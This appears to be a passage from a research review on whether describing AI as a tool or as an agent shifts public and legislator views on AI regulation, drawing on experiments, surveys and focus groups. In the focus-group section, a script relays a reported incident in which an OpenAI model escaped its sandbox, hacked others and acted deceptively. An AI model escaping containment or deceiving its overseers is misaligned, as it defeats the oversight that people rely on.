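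An earlier experiment, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), did find an effect on policy views. It showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. It told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They were also more opposed to robotics research.

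Złotowski and colleagues found that perceived threat statistically accounted for some of that opposition, which is consistent with autonomy making people feel threatened and threat then shaping their policy views. The evidence for the second step is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the description of the robots people received, not their level of fear. The video could also have changed something else, such as how useful the robots seemed, that affected both perceived threat and opposition.

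Two differences from the Corion experiments may explain why opinion on policy changed this time. Robots that can ignore an order are more alarming than an assistant that changes its reading plans. The policy question was also about what viewers had just watched, whereas people who read about an office assistant were asked about AI-enhanced humans.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured support for robotics research by asking 311 Americans about a US government funding programme and the use of taxpayers' money. Opposing research in this sense is also milder than supporting a ban, because a person can oppose a subsidy without wanting to make anything illegal.

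That study varied how human the robot looked and how capable it was, so it provides little evidence about autonomy, but it bears on whether perceived threat and policy views change together. They did when the video said that the new robots could outperform people. In that condition, viewers who saw a lifelike android rated robots as more threatening to jobs, resources and safety than did viewers who saw a small humanoid robot (4.88 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale), and they were less supportive of research (5.12 against 5.85 out of ten). Without that claim, the two robots seemed about equally threatening, yet support for research was higher among viewers who saw the android (5.94 against 5.21), though this difference was not statistically significant and each group had only about 80 people. Across all participants, the correlation between this kind of threat and support for research was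 −0.45, about as strong as the link between harm and bans in the Corion experiments.

### How close Corion comes to "AI is a tool"

The non-autonomous Corion closely resembles a tool, because it does nothing until someone turns it on and has no plans of its own. The autonomous Corion is an agent in nearly every sense that people argue about, because it sets its own goals and drops the ones it was given.

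But the two descriptions differ in facts as well as wording, because one machine can start itself and the other can't. The result is better evidence about what people would think if AI systems became more autonomous than about how they respond when a senator calls an existing system a tool.

Both descriptions used anthropomorphic language, referring to Corion as "themselves" and giving it colleagues and an unfair boss. This may have made even the non-autonomous Corion seem less like a tool, although participants still rated its autonomy very low.

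In Experiment 1, the descriptions changed Corion's perceived autonomy by 3.2 standard deviations but perceived harm from AI by only 0.28. In Experiment 4, the figures were 2.5 and 0.11. Suppose again that calling a system a tool lowered its perceived autonomy by half a standard deviation. If perceived harm changed in proportion, it would fall by 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect on policy views would be even smaller.

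That estimate could be too low, for two reasons. Corion is a single fictional product, and readers may have doubted that it had much to do with real AI. A politician who says that AI is a tool is talking about all AI, so listeners don't have to generalise. The relationship may also not be proportional, since the first hint that a machine might act without permission could frighten people more than any further detail about its independence.

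The participants were not typical Americans either. All four experiments recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the average participant was somewhat liberal. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared Prolific users with a nationally representative sample and found substantial differences in their answers about AI, even though the Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two Corions fair, but the effect may differ in size among people who spend less time online or have different politics.

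These experiments differ most from the debate about regulation in their policy questions. Legislators have mostly argued over licences, safety tests, audits, disclosure and liability, but the experiments included questions only about bans. Someone who worries about an assistant that turns itself on might well want its maker to prove that people can turn it off, and participants had no question where they could say so.

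## Existing public opinion, and messages about harm

People who hear a politician call AI a tool already have some impression of AI, and most also have a view on whether governments should regulate it. Those opinions limit how much one more description can change their minds. Researchers have also tested messages stronger than a change of wording, such as articles about lost jobs or wasted energy, and the results indicate roughly how far any message can move opinion on policy.

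### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to finish a sentence beginning "AI is like" and explain their choice. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, then used software and their own judgement to sort most of them into 20 categories. "Tool" was the most common, just ahead of "brain", and each accounted for about 10% of answers. Search engines followed with 9%, then assistants and robots with 8% each.

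The tool group included engines, calculators, hammers and Swiss Army knives. One participant compared AI to a scientific calculator that "still needs input to have an accurate output", which is close to calling it a tool. The group's 10% share probably understates how many people think of AI as an instrument, because the researchers counted search engines, computers and libraries separately. The four groups together make up about 32% of the answers, though some of these participants pictured an active machine, such as the one who wrote of "a computer actively thinking".

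The team measured how human-like each answer was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because people say "he is a teacher" far more often than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like answers rose by 34% in relative terms over the period, so a starting share of 20% would have grown to about 27%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. The data end before AI agents were widely used.

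Some metaphors predicted how much people trusted AI. Those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more, and the few who called it a thief trusted it less, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, use of AI, and how warm and competent the metaphor made AI sound. "Tool" was not a significant predictor. Adding all 20 metaphors to a model based on demographics and AI use increased the share of variation in trust it explained only from 12% to 15%.

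Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god", and that designers should choose their metaphors carefully. But their participants chose their own metaphors, so the results can't show that hearing AI called a tool would make anyone trust it less. The team also didn't ask about policy, so it is unknown whether people who answered "tool" wanted fewer rules than those who answered "god".

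### People who see more risk want more rules

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did have data on policy views. They analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July of that year. Four statements measured risk perception, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. Participants also said whether they supported slowing AI development and three bans, one of them on AI smarter than humans.

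The correlation between perceived risk and policy support was 0.60 for slowing down and 0.64 for bans. With demographics and several kinds of trust held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing down and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Political orientation had no detectable effect on support for slowing down, and its small effect on support for bans was no longer significant once perceived risk was in the model.

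Bullock and colleagues say that they could not test causes with these data, so the correlation between worry about AI and support for restrictions does not show that frightening messages make people want regulation or that reassuring ones do the opposite. General distrust of technology could produce the correlation, as it could in the Corion experiments. Someone who already favours a ban may also call AI dangerous to justify it. And some people tend to agree with any survey statement. They would score high on both risk and bans, because every statement was worded so that agreeing meant more worry or more restriction.

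In the survey, people who said they trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). That figure is misleading on its own, because the same people also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems. When Bullock and colleagues held trust in companies and AI systems constant, trust in government went with slightly more support for slowing down. Neither result shows what would happen if a person came to trust the government more.

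Those experiments are a better guide because they used nearly the same questions. In them, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm but did not detectably raise support for bans.

Besides fear, support for regulation is also linked to what people think of existing rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed survey answers, including views on EU rules, and found that whether people thought current regulation was adequate was among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements.

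### How much support there already is

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans in January and February 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 90% thought it was important for somebody to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them. This proposal is narrow and nearly everyone wants to protect children, so the result is weak evidence of whether Americans would support licences for AI companies.

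Broader rules have less support, but a clear majority still favors them. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* reports that 62.2% of participants in Germany and 63.5% in Spain wanted "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research. In a late 2024 study of the United States, Germany and Italy, 64% of people who had read no message wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

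A message can raise support only slightly when support is already very high. Suppose a message shifts opinion by an effect size (d) of 0.2. Support for a rule would rise from 50% to about 58%, but from 90% to only about 93%, because in the second case most of the people whose opinion moves already supported the rule. An experiment would need about 1,280 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the second change, compared with about 620 for the first.

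This ceiling limits the effect of alarming messages more than that of reassuring ones. Critics of tool framing expect it to lower support, and a rule with 90% support has plenty of room to fall. The ceiling could therefore explain why calling AI an agent doesn't increase support for regulation in an experiment, but not why calling it a tool doesn't reduce support. A rule with 64% support has room to move in either direction.

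Support also depends on a rule's trade-offs. In the Fathom survey, 47% supported international cooperation on AI, but only 34% did if the United States would have to give up some control. This drop of 13 percentage points is larger than the change any of the messages below produced on a policy question.

### Articles about benefits and risks

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), based on a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, found that people see both risks and benefits in AI and that the subject is not politically polarised. A speaker can therefore draw attention to either the risks or the benefits. In an experiment, Hou and colleagues gave participants a packet of articles on AI's dangers, which changed some of their beliefs, but did not ask about policy. The FrameWorks Institute asked policy questions but did not publish the answers, though other researchers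 have published theirs.

Very short messages about AI's benefits or dangers do little to change support for developing it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some people one sentence about how AI could solve the world's problems and others one sentence about how it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the positive sentence, 55% among those who read the negative one, and 58% among those who read neither.

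In May 2024, another team tested texts closer to real news articles on about 3,000 Americans. One group read 426 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. A second read 405 words on the same subjects, emphasizing errors, surveillance and lost skills. A control group read neither. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative, and the one on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive.

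The effect on views about regulation was smaller. People who had read about risks rated federal regulation of AI's development 0.21 points more important than the control group did, an effect size (d) of about 0.12. The article on benefits made people more optimistic but did not significantly change how important they thought regulation was.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim, so the groups may have differed in attentiveness. All three groups also began by reading that AI is the ability of computers "to learn and act like humans", so the experiment can't show how the articles would have worked after a description of AI as a tool.

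### AI and the environment

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a positive and a negative message about AI and energy use on 2,142 Americans. The positive message called AI technologies "powerful tools to optimize energy consumption" and said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative message warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half the readers of each message were told that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from a news report, but the stated source made almost no difference.

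The messages had large effects on people's beliefs but much smaller effects on their support for regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered them by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by 4.2 points after the positive message and rose by 5.4 after the negative one.

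In their abstract, Brodeur and colleagues report that the positive message lowered support for regulation, but the combined result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The more usual two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.14 for the positive message and 0.054 for the negative one.

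The positive message is one of the few in this research that call AI a tool and are followed by questions about regulation. It doesn't show the effect of the word alone, because it also contained encouraging figures that the control group never saw. If the whole message lowered support for regulation by only about 4 points on a 200-point scale, the word "tools" probably had very little effect by itself.

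The same message had a far larger effect on support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points. The message was about saving energy in buildings, so it gave readers a direct reason to want those subsidies, while its relevance to regulating AI companies was less obvious. People may need to see how a claim about AI bears on a policy before it changes their view of that policy, and "AI is a tool" has no obvious bearing on licences or audits.

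### Political statements in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read political news.

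The table compares the effects on policy in the three larger experiments. The effect sizes are rough conversions from the published figures, and those for Brodeur and colleagues assume groups of equal size.

| Message | Policy question | Difference from control group | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article on AI's risks | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | +0.21 points | 0.12 |
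| AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Stricter environmental regulation (−100 to 100) | +5.4 points | 0.11 |
| AI's energy savings (Brodeur and colleagues) | Same | −4.2 points, not significant | −0.09 |
| Pessimistic statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Whether politicians should intervene | +6.7 percentage points | 0.17 |
| Balanced statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Same | +4.0 percentage points | 0.10 |
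| Optimistic statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Same | −2.6 percentage points | −0.06 |

All of these effects are below the conventional threshold for a small effect, although the messages made substantial claims about jobs, energy or safety. Changing "agent" to "tool" makes a much less substantial claim, if any, and would presumably have a smaller effect. The alarming messages had somewhat larger effects than the reassuring ones.

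Battiston and colleagues' question about intervention is ambiguous, because a politician could intervene to promote AI as well as to restrain it. Participants also chose from a list of nine policies, and the slant of the statement they had read often made little difference to their choices. Reading any of the three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, for redistribution and for education, perhaps simply because it brought up the subject. But support for a tax on robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

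About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 people again and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). With roughly 750 people per group, they would probably have detected effects as large as the original ones but could easily have missed effects half that size. The American election and the collapse of the German government had also happened between the two surveys. Even so, the result is a reason not to read much into opinions that people give minutes after a message. A politician who calls AI a tool once may have no lasting effect, though these experiments can't show what happens when people hear the phrase every week for years.

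Participants held opinions on AI even when they knew little about it. Asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% of the control group correctly chose prediction over a fixed set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Random guessing among the three answers would have produced about 33%. Battiston and colleagues found no sign that the statements had a different effect on people who knew less.

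### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would move them, whereas the experiments above measure how messages affect opinion. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

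Messages about jobs performed best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were an exception, placing it fourth of six themes. The messages about children were the most consistent, all performing about equally well. One poorly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

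This method ranks messages well because people can't call everything important, but it doesn't measure how many people each message persuades. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade many people, or the highest-ranked one nobody. The study included no control group and no question about support for any policy, so the ranking doesn't show that talk of jobs increases support for regulation or that talk of extinction reduces it. People are also poor judges of what influences them, as the original beast and virus experiment showed.

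Battiston and colleagues also offered participants real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did, partly because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. The pessimistic statement, which had increased demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by about 3 percentage points.

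Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind stronger rules, and they give several reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to what touches their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the ranking exercise did not test them. Jobs were the winning theme, but focus group participants who cared about them seldom thought of the problem as political, and many felt that it was up to them to retrain.

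### A real incident

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. They point to online searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through open letters and summits on catastrophic risk. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches show interest rather than support for regulation, and other news could have contributed to the rise.

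Focus groups from the summer of 2026 show in more detail how an incident can change minds. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages appeal to them.

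The scripts argued for six measures:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that holds more widely, it weakens the argument that tool framing undermines regulation by making AI seem less threatening. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary tool can still want a kill switch, for the same reason that factory machines have emergency stops.

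The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to the script, an OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox" (the closed environment it was supposed to run in), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and participants brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

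Unlike the descriptions in most framing experiments, the incident gave people a new fact about AI acting outside its users' control. It changed how people saw the danger more clearly than it changed their support for the six measures, which they had already backed in July.

Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. How a policy is worded may therefore matter at least as much as how AI is described. In a survey about "regulation", some conservatives could express opposition even though they would support every specific rule proposed.

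This evidence is qualitative and can't show the size of any effect. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public. No group in August heard a script without the incident. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes could have helped make the later groups more receptive.

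## Legislators and local officials

No published experiment appears to have described AI as a tool to one group of legislators and as an agent to another. Researchers have tested which messages about AI get legislators' attention, and have surveyed legislators, their aides and local officials about risk and regulation. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by state committees on AI, says that "little is known about what factors policymakers consider" when they legislate on AI.

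### Emails to every state legislator

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting them to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers assigned six versions of the email at random.

Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, the control condition, contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some of the stories and expert information dealt with AI's economic and geopolitical importance, as in a story about growing competition between the United States and China. Others dealt with its social and ethical effects, as in the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

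Schiff and Schiff recorded whether recipients clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Their article on the experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, counts legislative offices rather than legislators, and some of the clicks may have come from aides.

Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information worked about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to a control email, 13 would have responded to a story. The researchers had expected expertise to matter more because people often call for more of it in AI policy. The economic and ethical emphases were equally engaging, whatever the legislator's party.

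The experiment shows that a story can get an AI message noticed, and that mentioning ethics doesn't reduce the attention a message gets. It doesn't test tool framing, because people use AI in both of the stories above. Countries compete with it in one, and police officers rely on it to identify a suspect in the other. A test would have needed two versions of the same story, one in which officers used software and arrested the wrong man, and one in which the software picked him out.

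A click is also weak evidence of what a legislator thinks. One legislator might read about Robert Williams in order to ban facial recognition, and another to prepare a defence of the police. The closest result concerns AI as "a tool of innovation", which Schiff and Schiff describe as a common focus in policy discussions. They were surprised that emails about AI's economic importance had no advantage, but those emails differed from the others in which effects of AI they discussed, not in whether they described AI as acting by itself.

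### From Twitter to Congress

Legislators may also pick up descriptions of AI from public discussion. Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this influence in 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He also used *New York Times* articles as a rough measure of the national mood. With lists of keywords, he identified three frames, or ways of presenting the issue: innovation, ethics and international competition.

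Schiff then used statistical models of weekly activity to see whether Congress tweeted more about AI when the public did. In a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI, 22% more than usual. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the last two were not statistically significant. Congress had much less influence on the public, with increases of only 1% to 3%.

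Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. The evidence for that influence is stronger than the evidence that it is limited to those topics. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points for the ethics figure and 8 for the innovation figure, so the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Members of Congress certainly became interested in ethics during the period. The ethics frame went from almost none of their AI tweets to about half, while among the public it grew only from 5% or 6% to 8%.

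People who add #AI to a tweet are not typical voters, and a news event could prompt both them and members of Congress to tweet in the same week. Schiff ran a second model in which public activity came before the response in Congress. The results were similar, but he still warns against treating them as proof of causation. None of his three frames corresponds to tool or agent framing. The innovation frame includes productivity claims that could apply to either a tool or a digital worker.

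### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships, one before and one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first, in April and May 2022, had 524 complete responses, and the second, from 9 May to 20 June 2023, had 504. Each used a separate random sample, so the results don't track the same officials over time.

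Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Most of the change came from Republicans, whose support rose from 43% to 68%, while Democrats' rose from 75% to 84%. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first, which alone would have lowered overall support.

By a standard conversion, the rise is an effect size (d) of about 0.4, more than twice the largest effect of any message on a policy question in the experiments with the public. Those messages took a few minutes to read, whereas the officials surveyed in 2023 had been exposed to months of news about chatbots, and many had presumably tried one. But the surveys were not a randomized experiment, so events other than ChatGPT's release may have contributed. For example, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency a week after the second survey began.

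The officials' expectations of AI's effects did not change significantly. Majorities expected it to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation between 2025 and 2050, and to weaken data security and threaten American democracy. They were less certain about its effects on the economy, discrimination and war. So support for regulation rose without a clear rise in expected harm. In the Corion experiments, by contrast, people saw more harm but were no more in favour of a ban.

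ChatGPT may have made the same dangers seem closer, a shift that questions about a 25-year period would not detect. Or officials may have started to see regulation as a normal response once company leaders were asking for it. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, policy support could change without a change in how dangerous AI seems, which is the step that critics of tool framing emphasise.

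Views on most specific policies did not change significantly either. Officials favoured measures on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems. The only measure they strongly opposed was a universal basic income. Republicans may have become more comfortable with regulating AI in general without changing their minds about particular measures.

Hatz and colleagues included one small experiment, a prompt about children who will still be alive in 2100. The prompt had no significant effect, and the experiment didn't vary how the survey described AI. Horowitz and Kahn's *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* reports an earlier survey, from October 2020, of 690 local officials on uses such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. Approval varied widely by use.

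### What state legislators consider risky

The same was true of state legislators. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey sent to the same population after the email experiment. About 2% of those invited responded, a total of 129 legislators from 44 states. Among them, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The table shows how many thought the risks of a particular use outweighed its benefits.

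| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Automation of labour | 30% | 18% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

These legislators seem to have judged AI mainly by what people would do with it, rather than by how autonomous it was. Self-driving cars worried them less than lists of suggested videos did. Autonomous weapons alarmed most Democrats, but so did police use of AI, which usually leaves an officer in charge. Only about 43 of the legislators were Democrats, so each Democratic percentage could be wrong by around 15 points, and legislators who answer a survey on AI may be unusually interested in it.

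### Surveys since 2025

More recent surveys have mostly asked who should regulate AI. In one by the firm CNCT Capitol Pulse, 86% of congressional aides (77% of Republicans and 96% of Democrats) said they would look first to government rather than private industry for regulation, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. Every aide in each party chose one of those two answers, so aides who wanted no regulation apparently had no way to say so. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported in February that the firm also found 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties.

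*What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a poll by the consultancy Penta in which federal policymakers and senior staff named AI more often than any other area as most in need of further federal regulation. But in April 2026, only 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI, compared with 43% for protections for children online. If wide support among staff has not made a law likely, a slight change in that support caused by the word "tool" would probably not determine whether one passes.

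Forty members of Ohio's General Assembly answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most used AI in their work, but they were divided or undecided on how to regulate it and which level of government should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey most relevant to tool framing, compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought that technology complements workers, while constituents were more inclined to think that it replaces them. Technology that complements workers resembles a tool, while technology that replaces them is closer to Jensen Huang's digital employee. This comparison is loose, since a mechanical harvester also replaces workers but people don't consider it an agent.

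Politicians and constituents also differed on policy, with politicians preferring long-term responses and constituents preferring protection against short-term harm. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups. This is direct evidence that politicians do not simply share the public's view of AI, although it doesn't show that people's views of AI cause their policy preferences.

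### Why legislators may respond differently from the public

Party is the best-documented influence on officials, and it affects their views on policy more than their views on risk. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar expectations of AI but disagreed about what to do. Among the state legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered social and ethical risks a major concern, yet 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. In the 2023 survey of the American public, by contrast, political orientation had no detectable effect on support for slowing AI down. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that legislators may still take their party's usual view of regulation even if the word "tool" reassures them or the word "agent"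 alarms them.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws, which show how the description of a problem can trigger party loyalties. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, and the bill barely got out of committee. Its sponsor then emphasised transparency, and the legislature passed it unanimously. But legislators had also weakened the bill by removing a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, so the wording and the substance changed together, as in several of the framing experiments.

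Lobbying gives legislators information and pressure that survey participants never receive. When Colorado considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among the groups that opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. Industry sometimes supports rules. In Idaho, the trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill because software that led to the release of more defendants before trial threatened its members' business. These cases show which side lobbyists took, but not how much they changed the votes. It is plausible that legislators who hear several interested parties describe AI will be harder to sway with any one description, but this is conjecture.

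A description of AI that persuades a few committee members might also influence the votes of colleagues who never heard it. *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, discusses research showing that legislators take cues from informed colleagues. When legislators moved to a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually co-sponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Nobody has tested whether this happens with AI, and an experiment that surveyed each legislator separately would not detect it.

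Legislators and local officials are short of expertise. In written testimony to a House committee in December, Noveck (2025) said that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that Congress's research and analysis agencies have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Just over half of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' surveys felt they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI means for citizens and society.

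People who know little about AI might rely more on whatever description they hear. The email experiment gives mixed support for this idea. Legislators in states without an AI law engaged more with the messages, which fits, but so did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which does not. The latter may have engaged more because somebody there had time to read the emails. Neither finding shows that the emails persuaded anyone. The Dr. A.I. study is still the best reason to expect inexperienced legislators to be more suggestible, but its evidence came from a small group of students.

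Tool framing might also reach legislators indirectly, by changing what active voters ask of them. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians when they set their agendas, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have more influence. In the Canadian survey, politicians in communities with high exposure to earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits. But this indirect route is also conjecture, and it adds another step to a process in which effects already shrink at each step.

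### How large a test would have to be

Experiments on legislators can measure their positions on bills, which are closer to votes than clicks are. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending bills. In a Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer describes preparing briefings on 16 bills and meeting about 75 legislators in a Southern state to see how information changed their positions. A similar study could brief legislators on a bill to license AI developers and vary only whether the briefing described the systems as tools or as agents.

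Even on generous assumptions, the largest Corion experiment implied a policy effect of only about d = 0.06. An experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small even if every state legislator in the country took part. The table shows the smallest effects that samples like those in this section would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming two equal groups.

| Sample | Participants | Smallest reliably detectable effect (d) |
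|---|---|---|
| State legislators who answered Jacobson and colleagues | 129 | 0.49 |
| Local officials surveyed in 2023 | 504 | 0.25 |
| Local Canadian politicians | 1,100 | 0.17 |
| All US state legislators | About 7,300 | 0.07 |

In the public experiments, no message had an effect larger than 0.17 on a policy question, and the one that reached it was a full political statement about lost jobs. A survey the size of the Canadian one could therefore test a whole speech built around the claim that AI is only a tool, but probably not the word alone. Zelizer's approach could partly solve this problem. If each legislator received briefings on several AI bills, with the wording varied from bill to bill, researchers could compare each legislator's reactions across bills. This would remove much of the variation due to party and temperament, so the study would need fewer people.
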